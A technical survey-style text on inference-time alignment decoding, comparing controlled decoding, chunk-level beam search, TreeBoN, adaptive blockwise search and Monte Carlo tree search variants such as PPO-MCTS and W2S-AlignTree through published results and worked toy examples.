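Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use one score both for reweighting and for selection. Their prefix scorer is a value function V that estimates the average reward if the base model finishes the response. They train it with two methods, FUDGE and CD-Q. FUDGE uses the final reward as the target for every prefix, while CD-Q uses it only for complete responses. For an unfinished prefix, CD-Q's target is the average of the scorer's own scores for all prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Repeated training carries the reward back from the last token to the first. Because CD-Q's target averages over every possible next token instead of relying on one sampled ending, it should be less noisy, and developers can train on existing responses from other sources.

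For tokenwise control, the decoder samples each token with a probability proportional to

p₀(token) · exp(λ · V(prefix + token))

where λ sets the strength. With exact values and λ = 1, the helpful opening in the refund example gets 70 percent, close to the 72 percent of the exact solution. The small gap arises because the rule balances reward against KL divergence one token at a time instead of over the whole response. For blockwise control, the base model generates K continuations of M tokens, the decoder keeps the one with the highest V, and the process repeats from there. A user can start reading after the first block, whereas best-of-K has nothing to show until all K responses are complete.

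Any of these methods can raise the reward by moving further from the base model, so Mudgal and colleagues plot results against KL divergence, increasing λ or K to trace a curve for each method. The better method has the higher reward or win rate at the same divergence. For best-of-K they use an upper bound on the divergence, log K − (K − 1)/K, and for blockwise control they multiply this by the number of blocks. Best-of-50 has a bound of 2.93. Blockwise control with K = 6 has a bound of 0.96 per block, so its total for a three-block response is nearly the same.

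The first experiment used the logarithm of the response's length as the reward, which requires no judgement, and the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family as the base model. Blockwise control with K = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, tokenwise control gave little improvement over the other methods. Blockwise control gave a substantial improvement but did not match best-of-K at the same divergence. It also fell short of best-of-K on summaries.

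The accuracy of the scorers probably explains much of this difference. When Mudgal and colleagues tested both prefix scorers on pairs of complete responses, each identified the one people had preferred about 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model that best-of-K uses. The results for length also support this explanation, since the FUDGE-style scorer predicted the length of finished responses much less precisely than CD-Q and did badly in blockwise control, where CD-Q did well.

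Shorter blocks gave lower win rates for the same divergence. This is partly because divergence was measured by a bound that grows with the number of blocks, so halving the block length doubles it. In two further experiments, the same scorer worked about as well as best-of-K on larger PaLM 2 models that it had not been trained for, and it combined well with tuning. At a divergence of about 5, a DPO-tuned base model with K = 8 matched the untuned one with K = 32.

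### Chunk-level beam search

Blockwise control keeps a single prefix at each step, so one scoring error can discard a prefix that would have led to a good response. Chunk-level beam search, the procedure behind weak-to-strong search, keeps several prefixes. Its settings are the number of prefixes to keep (W), the number of continuations to sample from each (K) and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

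1. Start with W empty responses.
2. From each unfinished prefix, sample K chunks of L tokens from the base model and append each chunk to the prefix.
3. Score every resulting prefix by its log-ratio under the guide pair, counted from the start of the response.
4. Keep the W prefixes with the highest scores. Finished responses stay in the competition with their scores unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all W responses are finished, and return the one with the highest score.

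If the guide pair has a different vocabulary from the base model, the decoder converts the sampled tokens to text and retokenizes it for the small models. The procedure doesn't require the base model's probabilities.

This example uses the refund prompt with W = K = 2 and made-up scores. Extending each of the two empty responses with two alternative chunks gives four openings.

| Round | Prefix so far | New chunk | Running score | Kept? |
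|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | "I can help with that." | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 | (empty) | "Thanks for writing." | 0.1 | yes |
| 1 | (empty) | "I'm sorry to hear that." | −0.4 | no |
| 1 | (empty) | "Refunds take time." | −0.7 | no |
| 2 | "I can help …" | "What is your order number?" (end) | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | "I can help …" | "Please call us instead." (end) | −0.3 | no |
| 2 | "Thanks …" | "I have found your order," | 1.0 | yes |
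| 2 | "Thanks …" | "We value your custom." | −0.1 | no |
| 3 | "I can help … number?" | (already finished) | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | "Thanks … order," | "and your refund arrives on Friday." (end) | 1.5 | yes |
| 3 | "Thanks … order," | "but it is too late for a refund." (end) | −0.2 | no |

The search returns the reply with the refund date. Its prefix ranked second in round 1, so a search with W = 1 would have discarded it. The search never revisits a discarded prefix, so only a larger W reduces the risk of losing a good one early.

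Several known methods are special cases of this procedure. With W = 1, K = N and no limit on L, it is best-of-N. With W = 1 and a finite L, it is blockwise controlled decoding with a different score. With L = 1 and every token in the vocabulary as a candidate, it is ordinary beam search over tokens. Zhou and colleagues avoid token-level beam search because sampling a few chunks from the base model keeps the response close to that model. A search over every token would need an explicit KL penalty, which is hard to compute when vocabularies differ and impossible when the base model's probabilities are hidden. The score can also be changed. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses the procedure as a baseline with W = K = 6 and L = 30, but scores the prefixes with a reward model.

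### Why pruning early can pay

Suppose a response consists of ten chunks, and each chunk adds a reward drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest of 16 such draws is about 1.77 on average.

If a response has ten chunks whose rewards are independent and standard normal, its total reward has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16. Best-of-16 samples 16 whole responses and keeps the one with the highest total. The best of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response averages about 3.16 × 1.77 ≈ 5.6. Selecting the best of 16 candidates for each chunk in turn yields an average of 1.77 per chunk, or 17.7 in total. Both procedures generate 160 chunks. Best-of-16 does worse because it can only select whole responses, and a response with an excellent third chunk usually has a mediocre seventh.

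*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a general version for sequences of m independent symbols, where a sequence's reward is the average of its symbols' rewards, each between 0 and 1. The number of samples needed to raise the average by a fixed amount grows exponentially with m when selecting among whole sequences, but does not depend on m when selecting symbol by symbol. For example, if each symbol's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, about one ten-symbol sequence in 93 reaches an average of at least 0.9, compared with about one 100-symbol sequence in 65 quadrillion. Choosing the best of four samples for each symbol gives an expected average of 0.94 at any length, because all four have a reward of 0 only one time in 16. However, the decoder has to evaluate the reward at every symbol.

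The calculation assumes additive rewards, independent chunks and exact scores. The paper stresses that chunks of real text are not independent and that the reward it uses is almost certainly not additive. If the opening alone determines the reward, picking the best of 16 openings gains exactly as much as picking the best of 16 complete responses, and pruning only saves the computation needed to finish the other 15. If quality depends on how the chunks fit together, no chunk has a reward of its own.

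Suppose the guide's scores in the example contain errors, so that each score is the chunk's true reward plus independent normal noise. The chosen chunk's true reward then averages 1.77 times the correlation between score and reward.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation | Gain from choosing at every chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.8 |

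With a noise level of 3, choosing at every chunk is no better than best-of-16 with an exact final score. But if best-of-16 uses the sum of the same noisy chunk scores, its gain shrinks by the same factor, to 1.8, and choosing at every chunk still gains about three times as much. The comparison therefore depends on how much less accurate the guide is on prefixes than on finished responses. This fits the results of Mudgal and colleagues, whose preference experiments used the more accurate reward model for best-of-K and the prefix scorer for blockwise control.

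### How wide and how often to prune

Zhou and colleagues tested different settings with chunks of five tokens. The table shows average gold rewards for settings that sample 16 chunks at each step. The gold reward is a stand-in for human judgement that is kept separate from the guide.

| W, K | Sentiment, gpt2-xl | Sentiment, Llama-2-7b | Summaries, gpt2-xl | Summaries, Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
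| 1, 16 | 4.61 | 4.09 | −0.20 | 1.35 |
| 2, 8 | 4.62 | 4.12 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 4, 4 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| 8, 2 | 4.36 | 3.75 | 1.01 | 1.65 |
| 16, 1 | 3.57 | 3.12 | −0.22 | 1.08 |
| 1, 1 (one sample) | 1.77 | 1.86 | −0.87 | 0.65 |

With W = 16 and K = 1, each prefix gets one continuation and the search keeps all 16, so nothing is pruned. This row is equivalent to best-of-16, so comparing it with the rows above shows the effect of pruning when the number of samples is equal. On sentiment, pruning adds about one point on both models. On summaries with gpt2-xl, W = 8 and K = 2 adds 1.23 points, while W = 1 and K = 16 adds almost nothing.

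Zhou and colleagues conclude that keeping only the best prefix suits the sentiment task, although keeping two does equally well. They suggest that keeping several helps the search avoid local optima on summaries. Keeping several would also help if the prefix scores contained errors, because a narrow search depends entirely on the guide's first choice. Such errors could explain why, with W = 1 on gpt2-xl summaries, raising K from 4 to 16 lowered the reward from 0.15 to −0.20 despite four times as much sampling. With exact scores, that drop would be hard to explain. On Llama-3-8B, summaries did about equally well with W at 2, 4 or 8, so the best width depends on the base model as well as the task.

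The best chunk length also depends on the task and is shorter for sentiment than for summaries. Shorter chunks require more frequent calls to the guide pair. Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 30 tokens with open instruction-tuned models, but 100 tokens with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's interface stored nothing between calls and the model had to reprocess the whole text for every new chunk.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the search, fixed at W = K = 4 and L = 5, with emulated fine-tuning on the larger GPT-2 models. Emulated fine-tuning did better on sentiment, and the search did better on summaries. They suspect that replacing single words, such as "hate" with "love", is enough to make a review positive, while improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text. The comparison somewhat favors emulated fine-tuning, because they report its best result from five steering strengths.

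### TreeBoN

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to much larger sets of candidates. In its standard setting, the base model generates 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. The search keeps the best 32, samples four continuations from each to get back to 128, and repeats this until the responses are complete. This is chunk-level beam search with W = 32 and K = 4, except for two changes to the scoring. TreeBoN divides each token's log-ratio by the token's position, so early tokens dominate the score, and it uses an ordinary reward model instead of the guide pair to choose the final response.

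TreeBoN generates the same total number of tokens as best-of-128 in this setup. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 prompts from each dataset, with three random seeds. With responses of up to 192 tokens, TreeBoN won 64 percent of comparisons on AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions, and up to 65 percent on TutorEval, which contains science questions. When it started from only eight openings and used 6.3 percent of the computation, TreeBoN still won 55 percent of comparisons against best-of-128. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is about 3 points, so this last result is better read as a tie.

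Qiu and colleagues also swapped the components one at a time. When an ordinary reward model did the pruning, the tree had only a slight advantage over best-of-128. The reward model's score for the first third of a response had little correlation with its score for the whole. When the guide pair made the final choice among 128 complete responses, the results were better than those of best-of-128 with the reward model at 192 tokens, but much worse at 384. The combined method therefore scores unfinished text with log-ratios and finished text with a reward model.

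Results from two competing methods that prune with ordinary reward models support this. Speculative rejection stops the lowest-scoring responses partway through, and cascade reward sampling builds a response from segments whose scores pass a threshold. When every method generated about 3,000 tokens per prompt, speculative rejection won 50 percent of comparisons against best-of-16, cascade reward sampling won 51 percent, and TreeBoN won 63 percent. At about 6,000 tokens, the figures were 49, 50 and 55 percent, in the same order.

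The weighting of early tokens seems to matter little. The win rate was 61.5 percent with plain log-ratios and 62.1 percent with weighted ones. It fell to 22 percent when the score left out the untuned model and used only the log-probability under the tuned one. The guide was a DPO-tuned version of the base model, with the same 8 billion parameters, so these experiments show that pruning helps but not that a small guide can do it.

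### Spending more samples on some blocks

TreeBoN and chunk-level beam search draw the same number of candidates at every step. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) varies this number from block to block. With a budget of 12 samples for four blocks, a uniform schedule draws 3 candidates per block, while a decaying schedule might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1. After each block, the search keeps the candidate with the highest reward-model score.

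GPT-4.1 compared the results with unsteered responses from eight base models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the decaying schedule won 78 percent of comparisons, while best-of-30, with the same budget, won 69 percent. For Mistral-7B on school mathematics, the figures were 77 and 54 percent. Across four datasets, the decaying schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in every case except Pythia-6.9B on mathematics, where it won 19 percent and best-of-30 won 22 percent.

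Most of that advantage could come from choosing block by block, whatever the schedule. A beam-search version isolates the effect of the schedule. For Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate on the dialogue dataset was 82 percent with a decaying schedule, 78 percent with a uniform one and 75 percent with a growing one. The order was the same for three other models, with the decaying schedule 2 to 5 points ahead of the uniform one. Even with 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the result is credible because the four models agree.

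Quamar and colleagues explain sampling more candidates in early blocks by the spread of the scores. On 50 prompts, the variance among candidates fell by nearly 46 percent from the first block to the second and by over 75 percent by the fourth, so the scores differ most at the start. In the ten-chunk model, this is not a sufficient reason to sample more candidates early. With independent blocks that have those variances, the schedule 3, 3, 3, 3 gains 7 to 9 percent more than 6, 3, 2, 1, because the fifth and sixth candidates for the first block add less than the second and third candidates for the last. Quamar and colleagues also found that scores correlate less with the final reward in early blocks than in late ones, which is another reason against sampling more candidates early.

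The more likely reason is that blocks depend on each other. In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into someone's computer. If the reply opens with a refusal, the rest will probably be harmless, but if it opens with instructions, later choices can do little to repair it. Quamar and colleagues expect the best schedule to differ by task, since a story may depend on a late twist and a program on its last line.

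A fixed schedule can't adapt to a particular prompt. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) instead reweights tokens only where the base model is uncertain, meaning that its next-token probabilities are spread over many options. Because this changes how each response is written, it can be combined with selection among complete responses. Best-of-N with this steering used fewer runs of the language model than ordinary best-of-N and reached the same or higher reward, but it needed extra memory for the value model that guides the steering.

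## Monte Carlo tree search over text

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every prefix it has generated and chooses which one to extend next. It can therefore return to a neglected prefix when the one it favoured turns out worse than expected, whereas chunk-level beam search cannot return to a prefix it has pruned. The method comes from game-playing programs. Kocsis and Szepesvári published its standard form in 2006, and DeepMind's AlphaGo programs used a version of it to reach superhuman strength at Go.

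### The four phases

The root of the tree is the prompt, and every node below it is a prefix. Each edge adds a token or a chunk, so a path from the root to a finished node spells out a response. Every node has a visit count N and an estimated value Q. One iteration of the search, also called a simulation, has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a node without children.
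2. **Expansion.** The language model proposes continuations of that prefix, and each becomes a new child.
3. **Evaluation.** The search estimates how good the new prefix is. Classic MCTS plays the game to the end and records the result. With text, that means generating a whole response at every iteration, so most methods score the unfinished prefix with a guide instead.
4. **Backpropagation.** The result travels back up the path to the root. Each node on the path gains one visit and updates its value, which is usually the average of all the results found below it.

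After a set number of iterations, a game program normally plays the most visited move. Visits accumulate on moves that keep doing well, so one lucky evaluation affects a move's visit count less than its estimated value.

### How the search chooses where to look

If the search always followed the highest value, it would never correct an early misjudgement. The selection score therefore adds a bonus for nodes that the search has rarely visited. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), is:

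UCT(s) = Q(s) + c · √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here s is a child and p its parent. Q(s) is the child's average result so far. Dividing by N(s) shrinks the bonus each time the search visits the child, while ln N(p) slowly raises it as the search visits the siblings. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts relative to Q(s).

Suppose a parent has had 20 visits, 15 to child A with an average result of 0.6 and 5 to child B with an average of 0.4. At c = 1, the bonuses are 0.45 for A and 0.77 for B. The totals are then 1.05 and 1.17, so B gets the next visit. At c = 0.5, the totals are 0.82 for A and 0.79 for B, so A gets it.

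A child with no visits has an infinite UCT bonus, so the search must try every child once before it repeats any. That is hopeless with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. PUCT, which builds on a 2011 paper by Rosin, avoids this by adding a prior probability:

PUCT(s) = Q(s) + c · P(s) · √N(p) / (1 + N(s))

P(s) is the probability the language model assigns to the continuation. The 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite for unvisited children, and the square root makes the bonus grow faster than the logarithm does. If A and B have priors of 0.6 and 0.3, their bonuses at c = 1 are 0.17 and 0.22, so A stays ahead. An unvisited child with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of 0.45, but with a prior of 0.001, the bonus would be less than 0.005. A search of ordinary size may never visit a token with such a low prior.

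### Differences from a board game

A tree search over text chooses every continuation itself, whereas in a two-player game the opponent can prevent a strong line of play. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the environment is just the growing text, so adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. One excellent continuation is therefore enough to make a prefix worth keeping, however poor the others are, which is an argument for passing the best result up the tree instead of the average. Wei and colleagues match the rule to the task: averages or sums for mathematics; maxima for code, where one working program is enough; and minima for answers built on retrieved documents, which are only as reliable as their weakest step.

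Searching over text involves many more possible moves than Go. A Go board has 361 points, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token chunks. The tree can therefore contain only a few of each node's possible children.

A finished game also has a definite winner. According to Wei and colleagues, tree search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming, where researchers routinely report gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding. There is no comparable way to check which of two summaries people would prefer.

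### PPO-MCTS: reusing a discarded value model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, trains both the language model and a value model, which predicts the reward still to come from each prefix. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) proposed using it to guide MCTS. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the value model has been trained on prefixes, and it predicts the reward expected when the same language model writes the rest.

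PPO-MCTS builds a search tree for each token it generates. Each expansion adds the k most probable next tokens, and the value model scores the expanded prefix. Backpropagation averages values, weighted by visit counts, and subtracts the KL penalty for each token, so the search optimises the same penalised objective as training. After S simulations, the decoder samples the next token in proportion to the visit counts, adjusted by a temperature. It reuses the subtree under the chosen token to search for the following one.

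The first version barely explored, because PPO's values can be in the tens while unvisited children started at zero. For example, at c = 8, a token with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of at most 5.7 after 50 simulations, which cannot overcome a sibling's value of 12. Liu and colleagues fixed this by starting each child at its parent's value. In their sentiment test, the fix raised the success rate to 86.7 percent, from 79.7 percent with the best of three values of c.

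The goal in that test was to make GPT2-large continue negative openings with positive text. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the PPO-trained model | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
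| Value model applied token by token, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| MCTS with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| MCTS with the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| Sampling after 9× more PPO training | 86.3% | 4.12 |

The paper's main comparison uses the value model to select the best of 50 responses, which overstates the advantage of tree search. PPO does not train the value model to match the reward of a finished response, so it scores complete texts poorly. Selecting with the reward model instead reduces tree search's lead from 35 points to 15. Longer training reaches the same success rate with no extra computation per response, but the text is less fluent. Combining search with longer training raised the rate to 96.2 percent.

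Human judges found the text produced by search more positive in 49 percent of pairs and less positive in 27 percent. They found it less relevant to the opening in 44 percent of pairs and more relevant in 37 percent. When the goal was a negative continuation, they found it less relevant in 50 percent and more relevant in 30 percent.

The gain on preference alignment was small. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate in human evaluation was 5 points higher than for plain PPO. MCTS guided by the reward model scored 1.70, slightly lower than no search, even though its outputs were scored with the same reward model. This supports the earlier warning about applying reward models to unfinished text. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that the search takes 2S times as long as ordinary sampling, or 100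 times as long at S = 50, before any saving from reusing the tree.

### An AlphaZero-style search

In the same month, *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested several searches with a separately trained value network. Most of the tasks were puzzles or reasoning problems, but one was preference alignment. For that task, the base model was a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 already tuned to follow instructions. The model wrote 50 responses to each of 30,000 training prompts, a reward model scored them, and the value network learned to predict the scores. Each edge in the search tree was a token, each node had up to 50 children, and the maximum depth was 64.

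The main variant, MCTS-α, runs ten simulations before committing to each token. MCTS-Rollout never commits to a token and starts every simulation from the prompt. A more traditional variant passes values up the tree only from finished responses.

| Method | Average reward | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.32 | 58 |
| Best of about ten samples | 1.52 | 580 |
| Always taking the highest-valued token | −1.30 | 62 |
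| MCTS, values from finished responses only | 0.16 | 592 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 1.93 | 809 |
| MCTS-α | 2.22 | 186 |

Choosing tokens greedily by the value network's estimates did far worse than ignoring the network. The highest of 50 imperfect estimates is likely to be too high, and this method does not take into account how probable the token is. MCTS-α looks ahead, averages value estimates and uses the prior. All three MCTS variants use the prior through PUCT, so it alone cannot explain why MCTS-α beat the traditional variant. Feng and colleagues conclude that deep trees need values from intermediate steps.

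The comparison of compute is less convincing. Choosing the highest-valued token requires scoring up to 50 candidates at every step, yet it counts as only 62 passes for a response of about 60 tokens, so the count seems to leave out most of the value network's work. In a separate timing test, expanding a token-level node took 0.067 seconds and scoring its children with a separate network took 2.02 seconds. Sharing one network and caching its calculations cut the scoring time to 0.074 seconds.

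Feng and colleagues compared methods on school mathematics at similar numbers of generated tokens. Ordinary sampling with a learned reward model solved 52.3 percent of problems, and MCTS-α solved 51.9 percent. They were surprised that such a simple method as sampling did so well. On the number puzzle Game of 24, widening the tree from at most 6 children per node to at most 50 raised the success rate of MCTS-α from 42 to 75 percent.

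Feng and colleagues also trained the base model on responses found by search. One round of this training raised the model's average reward under greedy decoding from 0.39 to 1.87. Training on the best of its ordinary samples instead raised it to 1.16. PPO reached 2.53 without search, but over several rounds of updates. MCTS-α with the retrained networks reached 2.67.

Both uses of search continued after 2023. Wei and colleagues describe a fast-growing literature that uses MCTS either to improve answers directly or to produce training data, with much of the work on mathematics, code and agents that plan actions. In alignment, *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARWIN, a tree search guided by a reward model. W2S-AlignTree (Ding and colleagues, AAAI proceedings, March 2026) uses a guide pair instead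 of a reward model.

### How W2S-AlignTree works

W2S-AlignTree builds a single tree from the prompt and chooses a response only at the end. Each node has a score R, which starts as the log-ratio of its whole prefix under the guide pair. One iteration works as follows:

1. **Selection.** From the root, move to the child with the highest selection score until reaching a node without children.
2. **Expansion.** Generate K chunks of L tokens from the base model. To keep them different, the method draws K distinct first tokens from the most probable ones and continues each into a chunk.
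3. **Evaluation.** Score each new prefix with the guide pair. If the response is finished, set R to minus infinity so that the search will not try to extend it.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add one visit to each node on the path, and raise its R to the highest R among its children if that is higher than its own.

The selection score is PUCT with one more factor:

R(s) + c · P(s) · √N(p) / (1 + N(s)) · (1 + w · H(s))

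For a chunk, P(s) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give 0.1, whereas their product is 0.01 and would shrink further as the chunk got longer. H(s) is the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which measures how undecided the model is. It is about 0.7 when two tokens are equally likely and 3.0 when twenty are. At w = 0.3, these entropies give extra factors of 1.2 and 1.9. Ding and colleagues added this factor because language models often put most of their probability on a few continuations, which can make a search settle too early.

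When the iterations end, the method selects the M penultimate nodes with the highest R, where a penultimate node is a prefix with a finished response directly below it. Among these nodes' children, it returns the one with the highest log-ratio. Finished responses get their real scores at this step because the minus infinity applies only during the search. If the tree contains no finished response, the method falls back on the node with the highest R.

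### Three iterations by hand

The refund prompt from the beam-search example illustrates this, using invented numbers. Let K = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.5, and suppose the first expansion produces "I can help with that" (log-ratio 0.6, prior 0.5, entropy 1) and "Thanks for writing" (log-ratio 0.1, prior 0.4, entropy 2).

| Iteration | Score of "I can help" | Score of "Thanks" | Extended prefix | New chunks and log-ratios |
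|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | (empty) | "I can help with that." 0.6; "Thanks for writing." 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 | 0.1 + 0.80 = 0.90 | "I can help …" | "What is your order number?" 0.2 (end); "Please call us instead." −0.3 (end) |
| 3 | 0.6 + 0.53 = 1.13 | 0.1 + 1.13 = 1.23 | "Thanks …" | "I have found your order," 1.0; "We value your custom." −0.1 |

In iteration 2, the search selects the first opening, which has the higher score, but both of its continuations end the reply. They count as minus infinity, so the opening's R stays at 0.6. The extra visit shrinks its bonus, while the bonus for the other opening, "Thanks for writing", grows with the parent's visits. The search therefore returns to "Thanks for writing" in iteration 3. Without the entropy factor, the first opening would have led by 0.95 to 0.67. Backpropagation then raises the R of "Thanks for writing" from 0.1 to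 1.0.

If the search stopped here, it would return the question about the order number, which is the better of the two finished replies. If the new chunks had similar priors and entropies, a fourth iteration would extend "I have found your order," and could find the ending with a refund date, which scores 1.5. That prefix would then be the penultimate node with the highest R, so the final ranking would return the reply with the refund date even with M = 1.

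The example also shows a drawback of the minus-infinity rule. In textbook MCTS, finished games provide the most reliable evidence about the moves that led to them. Under this rule, a finished reply has no effect on the values of the nodes above it, so the two disappointing endings do not lower the first opening's 0.6, and an excellent ending would not raise it.

The published procedure also doesn't properly handle a node whose children are all finished. Under the algorithm's update, the node keeps its own R, so the search can select it again even though there is nothing left to extend. The formula in the paper's main text instead replaces the parent's R with the highest R among its children. This would stop the search from selecting the node again, but it would also put the node at the bottom of the final ranking. Such nodes are common in the sentiment task, where every continuation has exactly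 50 tokens, so all children of a penultimate node finish together.

### Can the bonus compete with the score?

PUCT adds an exploration bonus to each node's score, so their relative scale matters. Ding and colleagues leave β out of the scores because it scales all paths equally. Omitting β doesn't change how responses rank, but it does change the relative weight of the exploration bonus, which doesn't scale with β. They tuned their GPT-2 guide with β = 0.1. If the tuning were exact, one point of reward would correspond to ten points of log-ratio, so c = 1.5 would have the same effect as c = 0.15 in a search that used rewards.

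With c = 1.5 and w = 0.3, an unvisited token with a prior of 0.2 and an entropy of 3 gets a bonus of 0.57 times the square root of the parent's visit count. This bonus overcomes a sibling's lead of 1 point after about 4 visits to the parent, a lead of 3 points after about 28 visits, and a lead of 10 points after about 308. These figures ignore the sibling's own bonus, which shrinks as the search keeps visiting that sibling.

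The bonus can therefore outweigh small differences, such as those between siblings that differ by one token. It matters less once the search has followed a branch far enough for the branch's running log-ratio to climb, because backpropagation passes that total up to the top of the branch. The paper does not give the number of iterations. In the sentiment task, chunks are one token long and each iteration deepens a branch by at most one level, so completing one review takes at least 50 iterations. After 50 iterations, the bonus in the example is about 4 points for a child of the root and smaller further down, where parents have had fewer visits.

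The experiments suggest that the bonus had an effect. Ding and colleagues found the best and most stable results with c between 1 and 2. Lower values made the search settle early, and higher values made the results less reliable. The best entropy weight for Llama-3-8B was between 0.3 and 0.4, while gpt2-xl did better with smaller weights. Some of this tuning might be unnecessary if the method rescaled the log-ratios within each tree to a fixed range, because c would then mean the same thing for every guide pair.

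### What each component adds

Ding and colleagues tested five reduced versions of the method. The table shows average gold rewards, with the two simpler methods at the bottom for comparison.

| Version | Sentiment, gpt2-xl | Sentiment, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, gpt2-xl | Summaries, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT with averages over past results | 3.67 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| UCT with the current result | 4.09 | 3.89 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
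| PUCT with the current result | 4.39 | 4.57 | 0.64 | 2.12 |
| Full method, but mean of children | 3.47 | 3.29 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Full method, but half mean, half maximum | 4.16 | 4.66 | 0.61 | 1.85 |
| Full method | 4.51 | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.18 |
| Best-of-16 | 3.63 | 3.98 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 4.35 | 4.53 | 0.48 | 1.89 |

On sentiment, textbook MCTS with plain UCT matches best-of-16 on gpt2-xl, falls well behind it on Llama-3-8B, and loses to beam search on both models. On summaries, it beats best-of-16 and beam search on gpt2-xl, but on Llama-3-8B it scores 1.40, below the unsteered model's 1.57. The search tree alone therefore doesn't explain the full method's results.

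Maximum backup makes the largest difference. Replacing it with the mean of the children, while keeping the prior and the entropy factor, lowers scores by 1.04 and 1.51 points on sentiment and by 0.32 and 0.72 on summaries. With the mean, the selection rule does no better overall than plain UCT. The prior and the entropy factor seem to help only when the search propagates high scores up the tree.

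Switching from UCT to PUCT with the current result introduces the prior and adds 0.30 and 0.68 points on sentiment and 0.49 on Llama-3-8B summaries, but nothing on gpt2-xl summaries. The switch also changes the shape of the bonus, so the prior may not account for the whole gain. The prior plausibly helps more with Llama-3-8B because a stronger model's probabilities are a better guide to which continuations are sensible.

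Entropy adds the least. Going from PUCT to the full method raises scores by 0.12 and 0.23 points on sentiment, and by 0.20 and 0.06 on summaries. Ding and colleagues attribute this gain to the entropy factor, but they don't make clear whether the versions with the "current result" also take maxima. If those versions don't, part of the gain comes from taking the maximum. The full method's scores are also the best from several settings of c and, for summaries, of chunk length, and Ding and colleagues don't state whether they tuned the reduced versions the same way. Given these uncertainties, a difference of 0.06 is too small to rely on, even though the full method's scores vary by 0.04 or less across random seeds.

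Maximum backup may help partly by making the search go deeper. A search that backs up maximum values keeps returning to its best path, while one that backs up averages spreads its visits more widely and may finish few or no responses in the same number of iterations. PPO-MCTS avoids this problem by committing to one token at a time. An experiment could separate this effect from better estimates of the branches' values by reporting how many finished responses each version found.

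### Why maxima favour overrated branches

When scores are exact, it is sensible to value a prefix by the maximum score among its continuations. Suppose one prefix has continuations worth 2, −1 and −1, and another has three worth 0.5 each. The averages are 0 and 0.5, but the search can pick the continuation worth 2, so the first prefix is the better one to keep.

When scores are noisy, taking the maximum also favors prefixes that the guide overrates. Suppose all prefixes in two branches have a true score of 0, and the guide's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the search has scored 3 prefixes in one branch and 30 in the other, the highest score will average 0.85 in the first and 2.04 in the second. The larger branch looks better because it has had more chances to be overrated, and it then attracts more visits, which give it more chances still. Even if every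 prefix in the smaller branch were better by 1, its highest score would average only 1.85, and the search would still tend to prefer the larger branch. Averaging the scores would favor the better branch, since the errors largely cancel.

Errors in real text are not independent, because a prefix and its continuation share most of their tokens. This weakens the effect of having more prefixes, but an overrated opening can also inflate every score below it. The algorithm's update makes this harder to correct, because a node's R can rise but never fall. If the guide scores an opening at 1.5 and all its continuations turn out to be worth 0.2, the opening stays at 1.5, and only the shrinking bonus can move the search to another opening.

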